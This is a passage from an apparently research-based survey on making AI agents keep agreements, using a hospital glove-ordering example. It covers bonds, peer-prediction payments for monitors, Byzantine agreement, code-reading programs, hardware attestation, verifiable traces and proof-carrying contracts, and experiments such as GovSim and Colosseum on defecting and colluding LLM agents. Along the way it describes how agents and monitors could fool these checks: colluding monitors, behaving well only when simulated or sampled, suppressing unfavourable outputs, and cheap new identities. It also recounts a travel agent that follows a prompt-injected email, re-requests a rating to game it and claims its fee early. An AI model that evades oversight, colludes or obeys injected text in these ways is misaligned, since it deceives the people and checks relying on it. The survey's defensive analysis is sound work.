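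With worse evidence, a bond can still deter defection but may not be worth posting. If q = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the bond must be at least 5, and an honest agent loses 1.5 on average. Cooperation is worth only 1 point more than mutual defection, so the agents would be better off with no agreement. As with trigger strategies, the bond is worth posting only if a bad signal is more than twice as likely after a defection as after honest play.

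A bond of 1.67 deters an agent that can choose, but it doesn't keep out one that will defect regardless, perhaps because of a bug or its operator's instructions. If A cooperates with anyone who posts a bond, this agent expects 3 − 0.7F from posting it and 1 from mutual defection without a deal, so it will post any bond below 2.86. A cooperative agent expects 2 − 0.1F, so it will post any bond up to 10. A bond between 2.86 and 10 is therefore a costly signal in Spence's sense, since only agents that will cooperate post it. The larger bond raises an honest agent's average loss to at least 0.29.

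Somebody must also decide when B forfeits the bond, and the money has to go to someone. If A gets the money, the penalty isn't wasted, but A profits by accusing B. If a neutral party keeps it, that party probably didn't see B's order, so it has to rely on reports from those who did.

### Witnesses with nothing to gain

Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, showed how a group can use reports from its own members even though each has a stake in the outcome. In their leading example, secret price-cutting, a firm whose sales fall may suspect a rival while other firms suspect nothing. They construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they observed, and a folk theorem then holds if the firms are patient.

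*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) describes how to remove agents' incentive to lie about one another, and applies the method to companies that agree to tell each other about security breaches, although each would rather conceal its own. After every round, each agent announces its private signal about the others. The group uses an agent's announcement only to judge other agents, so the announcing agent's own future payoff is the same whatever it says, and it can't gain by lying.

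Suppose a third hospital, C, joins the glove agreement and gets noisy evidence about what A and B each ordered. If C reports that B over-ordered, B gives A crates worth T points, and if C reports that A over-ordered, A gives them to B. C's allocation doesn't change. With detection and false-alarm rates of 0.7 and 0.1, a transfer of T = 1.67 deters both A and B from over-ordering, by the same calculation as for the bond. Honest agents average 2 points, instead of 1.83 with the bond, because each loses crates to false alarms about itself as often as it gains them from false alarms about the other. A and B can report on C in the same way, as long as the agent that makes the report never receives the crates.

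According to Naghizadeh and Liu, if either of any two agents defects, the remaining agents' signals must change in a way that depends on which one it was. If C can see only that the supplier ran short, it doesn't know whether A should pay B or B should pay A. The others must also be able to notice when an agent fails to do its part in a punishment, unless that failure would leave the agent worse off anyway. Naghizadeh and Liu's companies meet these conditions because each has separate evidence about every other, with a false-alarm rate below one half and a detection rate above one half.

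The theorem also requires more than two agents, since with only A and B there is no third party to judge between them. Obara (2009), in *Folk theorem with communication*, extended the approach to some two-player games and to correlated signals, building on Olivier Compte's idea of having players delay their reports instead of making them every round. Communication isn't strictly necessary, but it makes coordination much simpler. Sugaya (2011) proved his folk theorem for private signals without cheap talk, provided that each player can receive enough different signals.

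But an indifferent C has no reason to lie, tell the truth or even look at the evidence, so B could buy a favourable report with a very small bribe. Outside a model, it is also hard to make C's payoff independent of its report. C may compete with B for patients, or hope that B's hospital will return the favour next month.

A group can give agents a positive reason to be honest by comparing their reports. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) describes equilibria in which players monitor each other by what they see and hear, and cross-check messages to keep them truthful. Cross-checking can also expose defection directly. Suppose deliveries to A and B rise and fall together when both order 50 crates, because the same warehouse problems affect both, but this link weakens if B over-orders. When B has ordered honestly, it can roughly predict A's report from its own delivery,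 but after over-ordering it knows less about A's delivery, so it doesn't know which false figure would match A's report.

Wolitzky describes a blunter form of cross-checking for two advisers who both know the truth. If they disagree, the listener does something that both dislike, so neither gains by being the only liar. But the listener must be willing to carry out the threat, and it unfairly punishes witnesses with noisy observations, who will sometimes disagree even when both are honest.

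### Paying monitors for honest reports

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a payment scheme that allows for honest disagreement. It is meant for settings such as product reviews and online marketplaces, where nobody may ever learn the objective truth. The method, called peer prediction, treats one person's report as a forecast of another's and pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast is.

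Let two monitors watch an agent that defects with probability 0.2. Each monitor sees a bad signal with probability 0.8 if the agent defected and 0.1 if it didn't, and their errors are independent. A monitor sees a bad signal in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of cases. When it does, the probability that the agent defected is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. The probability that the other monitor also saw a bad signal is therefore

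$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.1 \approx 0.57.$$

After a good signal, the same calculation gives 0.14. The platform that pays the monitors does this calculation for them and records a forecast that the other monitor will report "bad", with a probability of 57% if the first monitor reports "bad" and 14% if it reports "good".

The platform then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who states its true probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, if g(s) is the forecast probability of report s and the other monitor does report s, the score is

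$$2g(s) - \left[g(\text{bad})^2 + g(\text{good})^2\right].$$

A monitor that reports "bad" scores 0.62 if the other also reports "bad" and 0.36 if it reports "good". A monitor that reports "good" scores −0.49 and 0.96 respectively. If the other monitor is honest, the expected scores are:

| What the monitor saw | Expected score for the truth | Expected score for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Bad signal | 0.51 | 0.14 |
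| Good signal | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Honesty by both monitors is an equilibrium, and each strictly prefers to be honest if the other is. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Kandori and Matsushima had already used a scoring rule for the same purpose in repeated games with correlated signals.

Paying monitors whenever their reports match would work with these numbers, but it fails when defection is rare. If the agent defects only 5% of the time, a monitor that sees a bad signal still thinks there is a 69% chance that the other saw a good one, so it would report "good" to get paid. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record, whose one disappointed customer expects the next buyer to be satisfied. Under the quadratic rule, which already accounts for the rarity of bad reports, the monitor would expect 0.57 for telling the truth and 0.49 for lying.

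Looking takes effort, and some monitors may have other interests. If the other monitor is honest, one that never looks and always says "good" expects a score of 0.61, while one that looks and reports truthfully expects 0.70. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if the effort is equivalent to losing less than 0.09 points. The platform can fix this by multiplying all scores by a constant, which preserves the incentive to be honest. If the effort is equivalent to losing half a point, the constant must be almost six. If someone offers a monitor a bribe of 1 point to call a bad signal good, the constant must be at least 2.7 to offset it.

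The scheme assumes that the platform and the monitors agree on how often the agent defects and how accurate the signals are. A monitor with better information may distort its report to bring the platform's forecast closer to its own, although Miller and colleagues suggest letting monitors report that information too. The scheme also requires the two monitors to watch the same behaviour, which is a more awkward problem for AI agents. Miller and colleagues warn that a seller who deliberately varies its service between buyers can destroy the correlation between their ratings. An AI agent could do the same by treating its monitors differently, and an honest complaint about the agent would then receive a low score.

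### Monitors that always say "good"

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is both monitors always saying "good". Each monitor then scores 0.96 every time, compared with an average of 0.70 when both are honest. If only one of them reported a bad signal, it would get 0.36. The agent could defect every week in this equilibrium without either monitor reporting it.

This happens because the platform can't compare a report with what the agent did. It pays for predictable reports, and a monitor that always gives the same answer is the easiest to predict. Honest monitors earn less because noise makes them disagree in about 21% of cases. Miller and colleagues recognise that raters could collude for higher payments. Scaling up the scores to encourage effort also multiplies the reward for collusion. Even without conspiring, two monitors that run on the same language model might both settle on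 "good" because they usually give that answer when they haven't looked.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that avoids rewarding consensus for its own sake. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted. If many monitors watch the agent from the example and it defects, about 80% of honest monitors report a bad signal. Those that saw one predict that 57% of monitors will report "bad", and the rest predict 14%, so the average prediction is 48%. Monitors that reported "bad" score well because that answer is more common than predicted. If the agent cooperates, 90% report "good", compared with a prediction of 82%, so monitors that reported "good" score well. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted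 and earns no such reward. The method needs a large group, however, because two reports are too few to tell whether an answer is surprisingly common.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013 that works with small groups if each monitor watches several agents. The platform pays two monitors based on how often their reports about the same agent match, minus how often their reports about different agents match. In the example, honest monitors match on the same agent 79% of the time and on different agents 64% of the time, so they earn about 0.16 per report. Monitors that always report "good" match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

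This removes the reward for lazy agreement, but monitors can still beat it by colluding. For example, they could agree to report "bad" about every agent with an odd account number. Their reports would then always match on the same agent and match only half the time on different ones, so they would earn 0.5 per report, three times as much as honest monitors. The platform would receive varied, highly consistent reports that contained no information about defection.

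If a platform can sometimes find out for itself what an agent did, Miller and colleagues note that it could pay monitors for predicting that evidence instead of one another's reports. If it checks a random 5% of cases, pays only for those and multiplies the scores by 20, a monitor that cares about its average score has the same incentive to be honest as before. This method is better because telling the truth is each monitor's best choice whatever the others do, so they gain nothing by coordinating. However, it requires some evidence that doesn't come from the monitors.

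### Getting everyone to hear the same report

Even honest agents can end up with different beliefs if someone tells them different things. In Kandori and Matsushima's model, all announcements are public, so everyone hears the same thing. But software agents often exchange messages in pairs, so a monitor could tell A that B defected and tell C that B complied.

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting honest participants to agree on a report when some participants may lie. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must coordinate by messenger although some of them are traitors. In a solution, all honest participants must settle on the same report, and if the source of the report is honest, they must settle on what it said.

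Three participants can't guarantee that the honest ones will agree on a report if they use unsigned messages and one of them may be lying. Suppose the monitor tells A "B defected", and C tells A that the monitor said "B complied". If C is lying, the monitor is honest and A must accept "defected". But A would receive the same messages if the monitor had lied by telling A "defected" and C "complied", so A would accept "defected" in that case too. C would receive the opposite messages and accept "complied" for the same reason, so the two honest participants would hold different reports.

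Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. The monitor sends its report to A, C and D, each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three versions it has. If D lies, A and C still have two true copies each. If the monitor lies and tells A and C "defected" but D "complied", all three end up with two "defected" and one "complied", and so reach the same conclusion.

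Lamport and his co-authors showed that participants using unsigned messages can be sure of reaching agreement only if more than two thirds of them are honest. A group of 100 can cope with 33 liars but not 34. The limit applies to participants, not to their owners, so an operator that registers 40 of the 100 agents could prevent agreement by itself.

Digital signatures remove the two-thirds requirement, as long as nobody can forge them and everyone knows which signature belongs to whom. C can no longer invent a message from the monitor, because it can't produce the monitor's signature. If the monitor signs two contradictory reports, anyone who holds both can prove that it lied. Honest participants forward every signed report they receive, adding their own signatures, for one more round than the number of possible liars. By then they all hold the same set of reports. If the set contains a single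 report, they accept it. Otherwise, they use a default they chose beforehand. This works however many participants lie, but it assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If nobody knows how long a message may take, the two-thirds requirement applies even with signatures.

None of these protocols tests whether the report is true. The second requirement concerns only what the source said, so a monitor that is sincerely mistaken about B's order will lead every honest participant to the same false positive. A monitor that tells everyone the same lie causes no disagreement, and its signature proves only that it made the statement.

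Using several monitors can reduce errors if their mistakes are independent. With one monitor that has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, deterring defection takes a bond of 1.43, which costs an honest agent 0.14 on average. If three such monitors vote, the majority detects 90% of defections and raises a false alarm in fewer than 3% of honest weeks. The bond can then fall to 1.15 and its average cost to 0.03. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing. If B's operator controls two of them, those two will outvote the third and clear B every time, so no bond is large enough to deter B.

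## Technical schemes for checking an agent's code, execution and actions

A software agent can let another agent see how it works, most directly by showing its code, so the other agent doesn't have to rely on reports alone.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players submit programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's text as input and chooses whether to cooperate. For example, a player in a game played only once could submit a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect".

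If B submits the same text as A, both programs cooperate and each agent gets 2 points. Otherwise, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so the two copies form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. B's promise to cooperate was worthless because B could break it, but B's program has to follow the text that A's program has read.

The rule is fragile. If B's copy has one extra space, both programs defect. Two developers working separately would almost never write the same text, and an agent that installed an update would lose all its partners. It would be better for A to accept any program that cooperates, whatever its wording. But Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can determine what every possible program will do.

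In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Nobody can exploit this program if its logic is sound, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate.

Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even if their code is quite different and although each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs do cooperate. However, the search for a proof may take far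 too long.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the simpler method of running the other program and copying what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and simulates otherwise. If ε is 0.1, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after ten runs on average.

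Suppose A submits this program and B submits one that cooperates with probability c. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, B gets 2 points if A cooperates, plus 1 if B defects, so B expects

$$2[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c] + (1-c) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)c.$$

B's expected payoff rises with c as long as ε is below one half, so B does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, B averages 2 points if it always cooperates and 1.2 if it always defects. The calculation assumes that B's program behaves the same in a simulation as in the real game. An agent with access to a clock or the internet might detect when A is simulating it and cooperate only then.

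In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models play games by submitting programs that could read one another's code. Some of the strategies were cooperative, but others were deceptive, so visible code doesn't guarantee honest play.

Two problems limit the use of program equilibrium outside such games. The first is that nobody forces B to run the program it shows. In Tennenholtz's game, a referee runs exactly what the players submit, but B's hospital runs its own software and could show A a different program.

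The other problem is that the readable code determines little of a language-model agent's behaviour. The code may be a short loop that calls a neural network with billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the agent will do when gloves run short. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Web 4.0* that developers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A could try simulating B's model, but it would need the weights, B's instructions and a good idea of the situations B will face.

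### Proving which program is running

Attestation addresses the problem of B showing one program and running another. B's operator runs the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A can then check the program as follows:

1. When the program loads, the processor measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone had changed even one character of the code.
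2. The processor holds a private signing key that B's operator can't extract. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key, so others can recognise the processor's signature.
3. A sends a fresh challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before. Without it, B could resend an old answer from a day when it was running the approved program.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint together with A's number. It usually also signs a public key that the program has just created for itself.
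5. A checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the number. It then compares the fingerprint with one that it has computed from source code it has read.

A encrypts its later messages with the program's own public key, so B can't pass them to a different program on another machine.

A no longer has to take the word of B's operator, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever wrote the processor's internal software and whoever reviewed the agent's code. It also has to assume that nobody has physically tampered with the machine, which is hard to justify when B's operator owns it. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors using a device that costs less than $1,000 and attaches to a server's memory. In some cases these included attestation keys, which an attacker could use to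 forge the signature in step 4.

Even a genuine fingerprint covers only what the processor measured. If the agent downloads its instructions after it starts, B can change them without changing the fingerprint. Attestation is most useful for a small program that people can read in full, such as one that checks what an agent is about to do.

### Traces, replays and certificates

For many agents, the host (the company or person operating the agent) sends prompts over the internet to an outside model provider and acts on the replies. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main threat, because it can swap the model, alter the inputs or write the output itself. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. It also examines seven platforms that advertise autonomous agents and finds that none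 made an agent's outputs fully independent of its host.

Under the scheme proposed by Grigor and colleagues, a public document lists the model and tools an agent uses and the kind of proof that must accompany each part of its work. The agent's outputs come with a verifiable trace of the calls that produced them. For calls that involve passwords or other secrets, Grigor and colleagues favour notarised transcripts. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the model provider and vouches for the record, so the host can't rewrite a reply afterwards. The host can still black out its password before showing the transcript. A notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one.

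A valid trace shows that an output came from the declared agent, but the host decides which outputs anyone sees. B's hospital could run its agent ten times, discard nine orders for 50 crates and send the supplier the one order for 70, with a genuine proof attached. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't prevent a host from suppressing or delaying results. They also assume that the model provider and other outside services behave as specified and don't collude with the host.

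*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) addresses agents that change after someone has approved them. An agent certified to write and test code might acquire a web browser from a plugin marketplace while its certificate stays valid. Zhou's certificates therefore include a fingerprint of the agent's full list of tools, and any change to the list invalidates the certificate. But for closed-source tools the fingerprint covers only the public description, so a tool's owner could change what it does without affecting the certificate.

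To check that the agent used its declared model, a verifier can run the model again on the recorded inputs and compare the results. Suppose that a share ε of the agent's outputs came from a different model, and that a replay would expose any of them. The agent passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If this probability is to be at least α, then

$$\varepsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

With α = 0.05, an agent that passes 59 checks has probably substituted less than 5% of its outputs, and it takes about 300 checks to bring that below 1%. Passing is good evidence about routine behaviour but much weaker evidence about an agent that cheats only in the one week in a hundred when cheating benefits it most, because such an agent would pass 100 random checks 37% of the time.

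Replay also requires a model to give nearly the same answer twice. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the least consistent varied 5.8 times as much as the most consistent. A verifier has to tolerate more variation from an inconsistent model, which makes it easier for a substitute model to go unnoticed. When agents pass work along a chain, a single agent that nobody can replay prevents end-to-end verification of everything after it.

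If B's declared model produced the decision to order 70 crates, a replay will reproduce it and B will pass the check. The replay can still help A, because B's operator can no longer blame the order on a tampered output.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes checking an agent's action against a logical rule. The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". The statement x = y becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

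For example, suppose the glove agreement allows an order of 50 crates, or 70 in an emergency. Let x be the size of the order, and let e be 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes

$$(x-50)^2\left[(x-70)^2+(e-1)^2\right] = 0.$$

An order of 50 always gives zero, as does an order of 70 in an emergency. An order of 70 without an emergency gives 20² × 1 = 400, so it breaks the rule. B can seal its values of x and e cryptographically and attach a short proof that they satisfy the equation. If this is a zero-knowledge proof, A learns that B complied but not how much B ordered or whether it had an emergency. This would suit hospitals that don't want a competitor to know their needs.

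But B could enter e = 1 on an ordinary day. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the numbers B sealed, not what happened at the hospital. Someone A trusts would have to certify the emergency, and the supplier would have to confirm that the sealed order was the one it filled.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, also require a proof before each action, but they combine it with a gatekeeper that can refuse to carry the action out. The four proposals differ widely in what they establish and how far their authors have tested them:

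| Proposal | What a successful check establishes | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigor and colleagues, December 2025 | The output came from the declared model and tools | Typically under 3 times a direct call | Working software, including a trading agent |
| Zhou, March 2026 | The tool list is unchanged, and sampled outputs are reproducible | 0.1 to 14 milliseconds per verification, plus a new model run for each replay | Tests by a company researcher on chains of 5 to 20 agents |
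| Gabbay, June 2026 | The stated values satisfy a formal rule | Depends on the proof system | Mathematical outline with small examples |
| Ciliberto and colleagues, October 2026 | No modelled outcome of the action breaks the contract | Not yet measured | Machine-checked theorems and code, but no evaluation of practical use |

### A travel agent that has to prove its case

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The contract limits total spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the designated consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model and prompt that both sides chose when they signed.

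The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock. It can act only through the Airlock's tools, and each request must come with a proof that the contract will still hold. The Airlock also keeps the passport and the agency's €300 fee. Both sides use attestation to check that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on.

The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again to try for a higher rating, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books one night for €900.

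Next, the agent reads an email that claims to be from the visa office and asks it to send the passport to a different address. This is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to redirect an agent, and the agent follows it. The Airlock blocks the transfer because the new address isn't the consulate's. The agent then claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock withholds payment. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

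The Airlock blocked the commission-seeking booking and the fraudulent email without detecting a motive in either case. It works out what the agent has to prove from the contract and from a model of what each tool can do. Let s be the current state of the bookings, spending and so on, and let i be the request. Write D(i, s, s′) if the model allows state s′ to occur during the request, and C(s′) if that state complies with the contract. The agent must prove

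$$\forall s'\,\bigl(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\bigr)$$

for every compliant state s that fits what it can see. After the first booking, for instance, it could not get a €1,200 room through, because total spending might reach €2,100. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise a request that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, since any statement about all the members of an empty set is true.

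Bookings and prices can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof has to cover a set number of the Airlock's update steps, after which it expires. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is quick. This scheme also means the family doesn't have to write rules for every situation. They set one total budget, and the agent can divide it between the nights in any way, as long as it can justify each payment.

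Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds throughout, whatever the agent tries, if the Airlock, the tools and the models of the tools work as assumed. In agreements between agents, this would prevent some defections instead of detecting and punishing them. Holding the fee in advance would also stop a customer from withholding the last payment. But the Airlock can't make a supplier deliver. If the agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, the contract ends and the family gets the €300 back but has no trip.

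An agent that can't find its proofs in time will also get nothing done. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often that happens or how much work it takes to write such a contract. They prove their theorems for one agent under one contract and leave the case of several agents sharing resources, like the two hospitals' agents, to a second paper.

### Identities that are cheap to replace

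When nothing prevents defection, agents have to rely on punishment, which does not deter an agent that can return under another name.

The most widely used public registry for agents follows ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single party controls. The standard gives each agent an identity that others can look up, and provides separate registries for feedback about agents and for checks of their work. An updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports 530,266 registrations between the standard's launch in January 2026 and 1 September 2026.

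Anyone can register, and many registrations probably don't represent separate working agents. On one network, 8,581 accounts registered almost exactly one agent each, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people creating accounts to collect free tokens. On another, 54 accounts registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per account would not stop the first pattern. A large enough fee for every registration would surely stop the second, although Shen and colleagues argue that fees would not.

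To deter B from cheating, registering a new identity must lose B enough points to offset what it gains. Suppose everyone trusts newcomers, and B defects against a cooperative partner, then re-registers the following week. B gains 1 point now and loses points next week. At δ = 0.9, that loss must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11 points, to deter B. If the loss is close to zero, B can defect every week and never have a bad record.

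The other agents could respond by distrusting newcomers. If they refuse to cooperate with any new identity for two weeks, B loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points by starting again, which is enough to deter it. With a one-week wait, B would lose only 0.9. But honest newcomers have to wait two weeks too, and both they and their partners miss out on the gains from cooperation during that time. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when participants can freely take new names, a community can't do much better than to distrust newcomers in this way.

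A long record is also weak evidence if it is easy to fake. According to Shen and colleagues, the feedback registry had received 505,567 entries, but from only 21,872 accounts. A single account wrote all the feedback on one network. An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that can be transferred with its accumulated feedback, so a defector could presumably buy a good reputation.

Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit that can be forfeited for each identity, or proof that a distinct person is behind each review. A scheme can also tie agents to someone who can't easily start again. In Zhou's scheme, every certificate traces back to a person or organisation, and an agent can authorise other agents but can't give them wider powers than its own. A could then hold B's record against B's hospital, which can't replace itself as easily as it can replace an account. None of this is settled practice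 yet. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final status.

### Bad rules and unwatched channels

An agent can pass every check and still defeat the purpose of an agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract for a family's trip that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent can prove that each booking complies even though the family ends up with a useless trip. Gabbay makes the same point about certificates, which can't establish that the people who wrote a rule chose the right one.

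Some terms cannot be formally defined, so the travel contract relies on a language model to rate hotels. Ciliberto and colleagues note that someone could write a hotel's description to trick the model into giving a favourable rating, and the Airlock would then accept that rating even if the hotel were terrible. They suggest testing the model on misleading examples before signing, and using other AI systems to look for absurd outcomes that a draft contract would allow. They have not tested how well either measure works.

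The proofs also depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. If the booking tool's description left out a charge that a hotel could add, the agent could honestly prove that it was within the €2,000 budget even though the family paid more.

Some actions never reach the checker. The Airlock isolates B's agent, but B's hospital could still phone the supplier and order another 20 crates. Ciliberto and colleagues propose protecting the resource as well as confining the agent. Here, the supplier would have to refuse any order for B that didn't come through the Airlock, including orders from accounts that secretly belonged to B. A would then depend on the supplier to enforce this rule and to know who its customers were.

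An Airlock would also enforce a collusive contract as strictly as any other. For example, it would hold A and B to an agreement to buy all 100 crates every week and keep the third hospital out. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need outside approval or disclosure before an Airlock accepts them, but they leave open who would decide.

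## Experiments on identifying defectors from messages and actions

If nothing prevents a defection, someone has to detect it afterwards, usually from the agents' messages to each other and their actions. The evidence to look for depends on how the agent defects.

### Six kinds of uncooperative behaviour

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, distinguish six ways for an agent to gain at its group's expense. Applied to the glove market, they look like this:

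| Behaviour | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share, often while sounding polite | B orders 70 crates every week |
| Strategic deception | Makes promises that it doesn't intend to keep | B promises to order 50 and orders 70 |
| Threat | Uses threats to make the others give way | B says it will buy all 100 crates unless A settles for 30 |
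| Punishment | Harms agents that break rules or compete with it, even at its own expense | B buys all 100 crates after A over-orders once |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early, so the others have to accept what is left | B orders 70 before A's system opens |
| Panic buying | Defects because it fears that others are about to | B hears of a shortage and orders 70 |

B orders 70 crates in four of these cases, so to tell them apart A would need B's messages and the time of the order as well as its size. Punishment is on the list even though the theory of repeated games relies on it to sustain cooperation. An observer who sees only the week in which B buys everything could easily mistake B for the defector.

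Kulshreshtha and colleagues implemented these behaviours in GovSim, a simulation in which four language-model agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. In each round the agents talk and then decide how much to take. The game lasts 12 rounds unless they exhaust the resource first. In the test runs, one agent followed an uncooperative plan that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and kept revising during the game.

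| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models kept the resource going for all 12 rounds when everyone cooperated, and the Mistral 7B agents exhausted it in the first round with or without a defector. A collapse is therefore weak evidence of defection unless the observer knows how the same agents perform without a defector.

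In the fishing version with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy agents and first movers destroyed the resource almost at once. Agents that made threats or panic-bought took longer, and deceptive agents took longer still. Punishing agents did the least damage because they took too much only after another agent had. Gathering several rounds of evidence against a greedy agent may take too long to save the resource. A deceptive agent leaves the others more time, but its messages are designed to mislead them.

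The experiment didn't test whether anyone could spot the defector. Three annotators read 30 runs and found the intended behaviour in 29, but they knew which behaviour to look for. Some defectors also made no attempt to hide. Greedy agents had instructions to be openly selfish, and one sample plan begins with the message "Going all in from the start. Maximum extraction mode." The software that ranked the plans still gave this one the maximum score for detectability, which the paper defines as how hard a plan is to detect.

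### Regret and coalitions

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure collusion by how much it lowers the group's joint score. They give agents a distributed constraint optimisation problem, a task in which each agent controls some of the choices and a known formula turns everyone's choices into the score. Because the auditor knows the formula, it can calculate what the score would have been if some agents had chosen differently. The difference between the best possible score and the actual one is the group's regret.

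For example, suppose the agents of three hospitals, A, B and C, share the office work for a joint warehouse. Each picks one job, and a job earns nothing if two agents pick it. The table shows the points each agent would earn for the team from each job.

| | Invoices | Stock count | Returns | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

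The best plan is for A to do the invoices, B the stock count and C the returns, for a total of 10 + 5 + 6 = 21. But B and C agree in private that B will take the invoices. C then tells A that it will count the stock itself, so A settles for the labels. C actually does the returns. The team earns 1 + 7 + 6 = 14, and its regret is

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}) = 21 - 14 = 7,$$

where F is the joint score, x* the best set of choices and x̃ the actual one. B and C together gained 2 points compared with the best plan, while A lost 9.

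Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret to see who benefited. Regret is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. A could have earned 6 points instead of 1 by counting the stock, so its regret is 5. B and C couldn't have done better, so their regret is zero. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the coalition, which is 5 here.

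Neither the coalition advantage nor the group's regret is enough alone. If C had told no lie and B had just taken the invoices, A would have counted the stock. Nobody could then have done better by changing only their own choice, so the coalition advantage would be zero. But B would still have gained 2 points and the team would have lost 2. The group's regret would reflect this loss, but it would be the same if B had made an honest mistake, so it can't be used to identify the cause. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare runs in which collusion is possible with runs of the same task in which it isn't.

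### What colluders say and what they do

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without hinting that they should collude. They tested 19 models this way. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, while the coalition advantage measured collusion in the agents' actions.

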